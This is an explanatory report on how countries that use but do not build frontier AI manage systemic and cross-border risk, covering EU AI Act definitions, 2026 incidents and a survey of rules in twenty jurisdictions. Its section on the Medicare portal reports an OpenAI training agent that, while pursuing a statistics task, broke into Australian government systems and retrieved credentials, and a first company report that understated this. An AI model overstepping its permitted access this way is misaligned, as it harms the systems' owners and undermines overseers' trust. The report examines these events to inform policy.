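# How countries that adopt frontier AI built elsewhere can manage systemic and cross-border risk

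## What is an adopter country, and what does systemic risk mean for it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a patient's file or answer a bank's customers, and that other companies can build products on top of it. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba build competitors. Very few companies can afford to build frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Most other countries use models built in those two countries.

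The developer is the company that trains a model and decides its safeguards. The deployer is the business or public body that uses the model in a product or service. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act of 2024 makes nearly the same distinction. A "provider" develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, while a "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for anything beyond private purposes. One company can be both, as Google is when it trains Gemini and also uses it.

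### Developer countries and adopter countries

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance—Part 1*, extended this distinction from companies to countries. They counted perhaps two to four genuine "developer states" and called nearly every other country a "deployer state". In between, they saw a grey zone of countries whose companies modify other people's models so heavily that a regulator might treat those companies as developers. "Adopter country" is another name for a deployer state, a country that uses frontier models but hosts no company that builds them. The United States and China also use AI, but each has builders within its jurisdiction.

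Why that matters comes out most clearly in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They define their group by what its members cannot do. A jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer "cannot regulate at the point of model creation", and has to govern models from companies it can neither license nor tax. Their test is a number. A jurisdiction counts as hosting no frontier developer if no company with its headquarters there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, going by published outside estimates. They took the figure from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers. (They also require some weight in markets or diplomacy, which is why they speak of "middle powers". A country without that weight is still an adopter.)

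France and Canada are close to the line between adopter and developer countries. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below 10^26 operations of training compute. *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, instead lists France beside the United States and China as a home of the most advanced AI companies. The two sources differ partly because of their dates and partly because they use different measures. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, outsiders have to estimate it, and one large training run could move France across the line. In practice, France can summon and inspect Mistral, but that gives it no power over Claude or Gemini.

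The EU is not a country, but Schwab and colleagues count it among their twenty jurisdictions, as a very large market with its own rulebook and, on their measure, no frontier developer. Hacker and colleagues read the AI Act as a case of deployer states acting together. The Act's rules on general-purpose models also cover European companies such as Mistral, which The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed alongside Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

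### Two meanings of systemic risk

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance. Schwab and colleagues quote the Bank for International Settlements, which defines it as a disruption of financial services that starts with the impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the real economy. They apply the same test to AI, and count dependence on a few model suppliers as a systemic risk if it could impair all or part of a sector with serious consequences for the wider economy.

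Suppose most banks in a country screen payments with the same foreign model, and a faulty update makes it block genuine transfers. Shops and employers stop getting paid. Each bank may have correctly judged that its own exposure, taken alone, was tolerable. The danger comes from their shared dependence on one model, and would exist even if that model were mediocre.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly, starting from the model's capabilities. *Article 3* confines it to risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act uses this definition to classify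 models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The developer may contest the classification. If that fails, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

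A model can pose systemic risk in the financial sense but not the legal one, or the reverse. If every clinic in a country uses the same older, cheaper model, its failure would stop them all at once, but the model may fall outside the EU class unless the Commission designates it. A new model above the threshold falls inside the class even if it has only a handful of European customers and no sector depends on it. The legal definition also concerns effects on the Union. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules describes the duty as one to assess risks "at Union level", so a developer can meet it without assessing what its model might do to the payment system of Kenya or Peru.

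For an adopter country, the broad definition of systemic risk is the useful one. It covers the risk of harm that spreads through a whole sector or society, however the law classifies the model. Cross-border risk is the separate risk that a decision or failure in one country causes harm in another, even if that harm is as small as one company losing a tool it relied on.

### One model from training to the hospital

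Many parties handle a model such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, before a nurse or a bank clerk sees its output.

| Step | Who decides | Where they usually are | What an adopter country can get at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Developer country | Nothing by right; tests by agreement |
| Release | The developer, sometimes its home government | Developer country | The terms on which the model enters the local market |
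| Cloud hosting | The developer and the cloud company | Head offices in the developer country, data centres in many places | Local data centres and local contracts |
| Integration | Software and IT companies | At home or in a third country | Local companies and what they sell |
| Use | The hospital or bank | At home | Licences, supervision, public budgets |

**Training.** Schwab and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities take shape during training, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. A hospital that tries out a model on discharge letters learns nothing about whether the same model can break into computer networks. An adopter country can see something of a model at this stage if the developer agrees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government,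 Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Britain is an adopter country because it hosts no frontier developer on Schwab and colleagues' test.

The developer decides who gets a model on release and with which filters, but its home government may overrule it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic said after the order ended that it would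 give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

An adopter country's own law can first apply to a model when the model is released. Under the Commission's interpretation, a developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there by any route, including a download, a cloud service, another company's product, or an API (the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to the model). A developer from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there before doing so. Such a rule is harder to enforce than to write, and Hacker and colleagues doubt that small states can do much to a company whose managers and assets are all abroad.

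**Cloud hosting.** Customers get Fable 5 directly from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A government can inspect a data centre on its own soil and demand that data stay there. Hacker and colleagues describe a draft EU certificate for cloud services whose top level required local data and a head office in the EU, though negotiators later weakened the requirement. Local servers would not have preserved access in June 2026, because the American order applied by the user's nationality, regardless of location, and access through the clouds stopped along with all other access. On 30 June Anthropic announced that its own services would return the next day and that it would restore access through the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

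**Integration.** Many hospitals and banks buy AI from integrators, which are software vendors or IT companies that build a developer's model into other products. These customers never deal with the developer. The Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, for example, has agreed with Anthropic to build Claude-based products for clients in finance, health care and the public sector. An integrator may fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the integrator's own examples, or leave it unchanged and give it documents from the client's records along with each question. EU law entitles integrators to documentation on what the model can and cannot do.

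The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat an integrator as a developer if it modifies a model using more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so hardly any integrator will reach the threshold. Hacker and colleagues had argued for a test based on whether the change makes the model riskier, which would count a company that strips out safety layers as a developer. They had criticised a Californian proposal, which set the threshold at ten million dollars of fine-tuning, for missing cheap changes with large effects. The same criticism applies to the Commission's threshold, since removing a safeguard need not take much compute.

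**Use.** The hospital or bank decides which tasks the model gets, who checks its output, and what staff do when it fails. A government has the most control at this stage, because the people responsible and their assets are in the country. Under the EU's AI Act, as Hacker and colleagues read it, a hospital that uses a general-purpose model for diagnosis may take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. But the hospital cannot retrain the model. Hacker and colleagues, who are optimistic about regulating deployers, accept that this cannot deal with some risks of general-purpose AI.

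### Access through a server and downloaded weights

Fable 5 runs on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and customers send it requests. A developer that provides a model this way can watch for misuse, fix a weakness for all customers at once, and withdraw the model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for thirty days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. The law on this kind of access is unsettled. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company has "exported" anything when someone abroad types a question and gets a reply.

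With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. A hospital group or ministry that holds a copy hosts the model itself, so no order from Washington or Beijing will switch that copy off. The organisation could still lose access to the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China may restrict its companies' future models.

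The drawback of open weights is that nobody can recall or repair the copies, including those in the hands of criminals. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American assessment in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with their safeguards disabled. So an adopter country that prefers open weights gains continuity but gives up some capability and has to supply its own monitoring. Its choice also does not protect it from other people's copies.

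### Five million people or two hundred million

An adopter country cannot set the capabilities of the models it uses, whether it has 5 million people or 200 million. Woodward and Rogoyski think that only a handful of states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, but that others can gain control over data, deployment and the machines that run a model. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) likewise treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable, but says countries have choices in how they deploy it. Schwab and colleagues scored the jurisdictions they studied on national weight and found that the score predicted little about the rules each had made, and the jurisdictions' shared lack of a frontier developer was a better guide to those rules.

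The larger and smaller countries have different means of managing risk. The larger one can offer developers a market they would not want to lose, can buy enough to get a supplier's attention, and is more likely to have the staff to test models itself. The smaller one will find it hard to impose a fine on a company in California. It may also have so few large banks that two or three purchasing decisions could put the whole banking sector on one model. But those banks answer to a domestic supervisor, and Hacker and colleagues expect even small jurisdictions to be able to enforce rules on local deployers. They add that international standards bodies usually give each national member one vote, whatever its population.

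## How do risks from foreign models reach a country that did not build them?

In 2026, frontier models caused trouble in four ways for countries that had not built them. In June, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website during training. By then, Anthropic had built a model that found security flaws faster than people could fix them, and was choosing who could use it. Also in June, a US order cut all foreigners off from two of Anthropic's newest models. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the US government first. Much of the harm people feared from these events has not happened, and an adopter country could do more about some of these events than others.

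### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme Medicare, ran a public website where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI never meant to release it and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the agent had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese assumed the research had a commercial motive, but OpenAI said it sets its models such questions as practice in finding and interpreting published information.

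The agent struggled to find the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. It then got behind the public pages of the Medicare portal, where it ran commands, read internal files and source code, retrieved statistics and wrote files. OpenAI and the government both say it did not reach any patient's records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information it did reach "not particularly sensitive".

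OpenAI's models also visited three other Australian sites. They queried a reporting system at Victoria's health department using an exposed access key they had found, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information was meant to be public. A model obtained configuration data and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau through a public mapping tool. The material the models downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already.

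The following sequence comes from the tabled documents and an Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. (18 June in the United States) |
| July | OpenAI begins to review old training runs, after its agents hacked the American technology company Hugging Face |
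| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the e-mail in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the weakness is real |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator |
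| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, and its security team knew for at least the last 29. The Australian government then took nine more days to pass the news from a shared inbox to the people who coordinate its response. The e-mail was also wrong, or at least incomplete, on one point. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that let someone into a system. Later that month, it said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. Australia had no independent record to check either version against. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September.

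OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, even with partial information, and to search test runs back to November 2025 for other breaches. Kwon also said that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such incidents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites by its models and would have reported any within days.

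Australia could not have prevented the training run. It had not bought the model, and nobody had offered it for sale there. A country that had banned every OpenAI product would have been just as exposed, because the agent needed only a website it could reach over the internet. OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion, and has since added network restrictions, more monitoring and controls on live internet access.

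Australia did control the portal. Human attackers could also have exploited its weakness, and fixing it would have kept this agent out. The agent's failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare suggests that ordinary access controls can stop an agent of this kind, although this one then found an easier target elsewhere. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* reached a similar view of the defences. It advised agencies to retire old technology, take systems off the public internet where they can, and move data into secure central stores. A public statistics service has to stay online, but the government could have kept less data behind it.

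Once the agent was inside, Australia could only respond, but its security agencies had not noticed the intrusion, and the government did not know about it for almost three months. PM&C also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, and that officials were slow to see the wider policy questions in a case where nobody had meant harm. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It has since backed 18 recommendations on AI safety, according to *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026), and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

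An agent intruded into a government system, and researchers lost a website they used. The larger fear is that another agent, given an equally harmless task, will get into patient records or the systems that run a hospital. PM&C expects more incidents and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable ones outside Australia.

### Security flaws, and who gets to look for them

The agent in Australia broke in while looking for a statistic, but people will also use models to break in deliberately. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding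 Project Glasswing* (2026).

That number comes from the company that makes the model, and it does not show how many of the flaws an attacker would have found without Mythos. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

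Adopter countries would face this danger even if nobody misused Mythos itself. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, presented a month later, somewhat supported that forecast, although it is weaker at hacking than the leading American models.

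On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Its announcement did not name the countries. Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them. According to its article *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, the Indian members were a small number of organisations whose names were not disclosed. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung and NATO were also in the new group. Anthropic admits organisations, not countries, so a government gains no access of its own when a power company on its territory joins.

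Anthropic looked for Glasswing members whose software very many people depend on. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A country of 5 million has no national system of that size, but it still benefits when a member repairs software that its hospitals and water companies also use. Anthropic says that most of the new members provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own. But software that a local firm wrote for the country's tax office will probably have to wait. Repairs to shared software also protect only the organisations that install them. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it closed, so an organisation that is slow to update may be in more danger after the fix is published than before.

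The case for rationing access is that the same hacking skills serve both attack and defence. Anthropic wrote in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level hacking ability. A general release would have given criminals the model at the same time as hospitals. However, Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced tools, and only about 200 organisations had access after the extension. Anthropic said it would admit more, in the United States and abroad, but it decides which ones and when.

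An adopter country can't prevent this risk, because it can't stop companies elsewhere from building such models, but it can reduce the damage. Much of that work needs no access to Mythos. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws, because models find so many. A government can pay people to do this and set deadlines for its own agencies to install updates. It can also scan its code with models on general sale, which are less capable but better than nothing. The 10,000 flaws are evidence of how exposed everyone already was, but it is still a forecast that attacks will become cheaper and more frequent.

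### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic worked with the US government for several weeks before extending Glasswing. Ten days later, the government overruled the company's choice of customers.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off foreign nationals, three days after it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. DW reported the company's reply that its own tests had found only a few bugs, all already known.

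CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. The order applied by nationality, so it covered an Indian engineer working in Texas, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not an American working in Delhi. Service stopped for all users because a company that sells access over the internet can often tell where its customers are but seldom knows their nationality.

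The US government lifted the limits in stages. On 26 June, a Commerce Department letter allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). These were more than 100 companies and institutions, described as American in The Business Times' headline, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, and it began to return the next day.

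Washington's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners was a softer restriction than a shutdown. A limit imposed at launch doesn't interrupt anything, because the people it excludes haven't started using the model. But it leaves companies and security teams in an adopter country working with older tools than the vetted partners have. That disadvantage is hard to see and could last much longer than a shutdown.

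Customers did lose access to Fable 5, but the harm was probably small. The model had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a hospital or bank to have built much on it, and customers could go back to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. Governments do have reason to fear a similar order against a model that much of a country's economy has used for years, because a decision in Washington would then cause a shared-supplier failure in that country.

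Another order might also affect foreign users more than American ones. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the American use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users. If developers build such controls, they will be able to obey the next order without cutting off their American customers. Those customers also lost service in June and had their own reasons to want it back, but foreign users may not have their help next time.

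Adopter countries could not have prevented the order, which was a matter between the US government and an American company, but they could have reduced its effect in advance. An organisation that keeps a second model ready, and has tested that its work can move to it, loses less when the first becomes unavailable than one that can only wait for access to return. The second model should preferably not be American, because an order that reaches one American developer can reach another.

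### A weakness in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps payments and messages secret, and lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both have brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

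The companies told the US government first. On 2 December, three days before the companies said anything publicly, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. The United States also briefed Britain. The British cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), though it too saw no immediate threat. Governments that received no briefing had only the public statement to rely on.

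There is a good argument for telling few people, because each briefing risks a leak, and a leaked method would endanger every country, including those that had not been told. But a government that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot tell which of its systems to fix first, or whether somebody will soon be able to read encrypted messages that a rival recorded years ago. It also has to trust that those who do know will not use the knowledge against it, which is difficult because the National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones.

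Nobody has reported an attack that uses the weaknesses. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the weaknesses do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Bitcoin's price still fell sharply, so some people lost money because of the news alone.

An adopter country could not have prevented the discovery. The models were unreleased, like the agent in Australia, so a rule that applies when a model enters the market would not have covered them. But the country can reduce the danger without knowing the secret, because the remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards, which are public and open to any government. A government that has not been briefed does not know how urgent the work is or where to begin. The work is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are and still do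 not expect to finish until some time in the first half of 2027. Countries that had already begun to replace their old cryptography because of concern about quantum computers have less left to do.

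## What rules have adopter countries made so far?

Many adopter countries have written rules about general-purpose AI, but very few have placed a legal duty on the companies that build the models. The best evidence is the mapping of twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues published in August 2026. They went through each jurisdiction's AI laws and strategies section by section, recording whom each section addresses, what it requires or recommends, and whether it is binding. Most earlier surveys only listed the laws and strategies.

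### How the mapping works

The twenty jurisdictions are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, the EU, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. Five researchers searched statute books, official gazettes and ministry websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, and documents that dealt with risks specific to such models. They found 101, including statutes, guidance, national strategies and bills not yet passed.

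They then extracted every provision in four areas, covering the stages from before a model's release to after it has done harm: assessing systemic risk in the broad sense, evaluating models and checking claims about them, setting prohibitions and monitoring breaches, and reporting serious incidents. A provision is usually one section of a document, so a high count means that a country has written a lot, not that its rules are strict.

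The mapping has 382 provisions and 205 absences. The researchers recorded an absence when a completed search found nothing in an area. This distinguishes a country without a rule from one that nobody checked, which an ordinary inventory does not do. An absence is less certain than a provision, because a better search might find something. South Africa has no provisions in any of the four areas, and its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026.

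### 85 binding provisions

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law now in force. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea 8. The other 21 come from Taiwan, Australia, Singapore, Peru, Canada, India and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection rules.

Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Seven of these (Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland) have no binding instrument in the mapping. France and Germany are included only because their binding rules come from the EU. The tenth is apparently the UAE, whose only binding provisions apply inside the Dubai free zone.

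The gap between the rules countries have written and those they have made binding is clearest in evaluation. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and two of those six only set up institutions. Ninety of the 136 allow the organisation responsible for a model or system to check it itself. Most provisions name a kind of test without saying what result would count as a failure.

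### Who has to obey

The countries' rules cover much the same subjects. Eleven of the twenty countries have provisions in all four areas, if EU law is counted for France and Germany. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, compares the United States, China, the EU and the "middle powers" and also finds that they share broad objectives but have different priorities.

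Adopter countries' binding rules mostly apply to users, buyers and firms that a regulator already supervises. The UK's twelve binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none applies to the provider of a general-purpose model. Brazil's binding rules come from criminal law, a resolution on the courts' own use of AI, and an electoral resolution. The electoral rules apply to whoever distributes synthetic campaign material, not to the company whose model produced it. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require developers to assess the risks of their models.

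Of 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban an outcome. A regulator can test an AI system for a banned capability before release, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after someone breaks it. More than half of the prohibitions include no method for detecting a breach.

Schwab and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because governments gave the work to institutions they already had. Of the 144 public bodies in the mapping, governments created only 31 for AI. A financial supervisor can tell a bank how to handle AI without waiting for a new law, but it has no such authority over a developer in California. Eleven jurisdictions have also set up a body to test models, but only the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has power over the companies concerned and can act on what it finds.

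Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks that countries without a frontier developer have little hope of constraining one and should concentrate on how people use models. Schwab and colleagues, who set out to test his argument, reply that most of these countries already do so. They see this as a different way of designing rules rather than a shortfall.

That seems right for harm that passes through a local organisation, such as a hospital that relies on a bad summary of a patient's file. It is less convincing for the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, because a duty on Australian deployers would not have applied to anyone. Rules for individual deployers also do little about many banks depending on the same model. In the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining incident reports from different companies. Only two of the risk-assessment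 provisions concern the market for models, and both come from a 2024 review by the UK's competition authority.

### Does South Korea make developers test their models?

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. They say in their abstract that none does, but in the body of the paper they name two binding provisions that reach the developer: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026.

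Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act does not oblige any developer to have its model tested. In the official English version, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) gives the article the heading "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", and a company can decline an offer of support. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policy, describes the certification as voluntary. The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* reported that the law lets the government support certification led by the private sector.

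South Korea, like the EU, binds developers. Article 32 of its AI Framework Act is headed "Obligation to ensure AI safety". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, it requires companies whose systems exceed a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to send the results to the ministry. Schwab and colleagues count these assessment duties under systemic risk, separately from evaluation. In practice the two overlap, because a company can hardly assess what a model might do without testing it, but a duty to assess leaves the company more freedom over how to test than a duty to evaluate does.

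South Korea also plans to enforce its AI law lightly at first. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that the government would hold off fines for at least a year and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

### Six ways of arranging the rules

Schwab and colleagues describe six legal architectures, meaning ways in which a country combines statutes, guidance and strategies.

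| Architecture | Example | What the country has |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored in one AI statute | South Korea | A Framework Act, with a decree and guidance beneath it |
| Inherited from the EU | Germany | The EU AI Act, which applies directly, plus domestic guidance and strategy |
| Distributed over many documents | United Kingdom | Sixteen documents, of which two are binding, each for a particular sector |
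| Announced in a strategy | Kenya | A national strategy, a code of practice and a bill |
| Binding in some sectors only | Taiwan | Two sectoral statutes and a non-binding framework for classifying AI risks |
| Proposal only | Chile | One bill |

Each arrangement has a weak point. Germany gets binding duties on developers without having to write them, but the most powerful enforcer is the European Commission. South Korea can change the details of its Act by decree, and a decree also settles how far the Act's exemption for defence and national security extends. The UK has more documents than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but it places no binding duties on developers of general-purpose models as such.

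Schwab and colleagues do not place Canada, India, Israel, Japan or Peru in any of the six groups. They describe Switzerland, which is outside the EU, as close to the inherited type because experts who reviewed the Swiss findings think it relies on the reach of the EU AI Act. In that case, Swiss users benefit only if developers also do for them what EU law requires for EU customers.

### Guidance that firms obey anyway

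The mapping includes five Japanese documents, none of them binding law. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of government guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds, which named no supplier, though everyone understood which one it meant. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI also has no legal force, but companies have to meet its requirements to get a government contract.

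In a February 2026 guidance note on AI, the UAE's Central Bank told banks and other licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The note is not a law, but a firm that ignores it risks its licence, according to an expert review of the UAE findings.

Japan and the UAE get companies to comply because Japan can withhold a government contract and the UAE can withhold a licence. Japan can put pressure on a foreign developer that sells to the Japanese state. The UAE can do so indirectly, if a bank in Dubai writes the Central Bank's demands into its contract with the developer. A developer that needs neither the government contract nor the bank's business can ignore the guidance.

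The 22% figure therefore understates the pressure on companies. Schwab and colleagues class 55 provisions as recommendations from bodies that have enforcement powers. Counting all of them as binding would raise the share to at most 37%, which still leaves out Japan's purchasing requirements. The researchers did not set out to observe how often companies comply, and they interviewed experts only on Canada, Chile and Japan.

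According to the Chilean interviews, the national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

### The bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria

Some of the most demanding rules in the mapping are not yet law. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have each drafted a bill that would require providers to assess and evaluate their AI. As of 30 July 2026, all four bills were still in committee.

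Brazil's AI bill has been before the legislature since May 2023. Its progress matters more for developers, who have no general duties in Brazil yet, than for courts and election campaigns, where binding rules already apply.

Chile's bill dates from May 2024 and looks the least likely to pass. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to go further in its present form. One said universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's revised text, which closely follows the EU AI Act. Both said the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported the bill.

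Nigeria's AI provisions date from November 2025 and are part of a wider bill on the digital economy and electronic government. They would have a regulator accredit AI auditors and a minister report every year on compliance. Kenya's bill, from February 2026, also provides for accredited auditors and would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that countries with smaller AI industries write stricter rules, but they say their data cannot settle the question. The four bills are also weak evidence for this, since nobody has had to enforce them.

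### How reliable is the mapping?

Anthropic's language model Claude Opus helped produce 471 of the 587 records (about 80%). It found candidate passages and suggested classifications, and a researcher then checked every entry against the original document. The team relied on translation for 98 of those records because it lacked strong readers of Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean.

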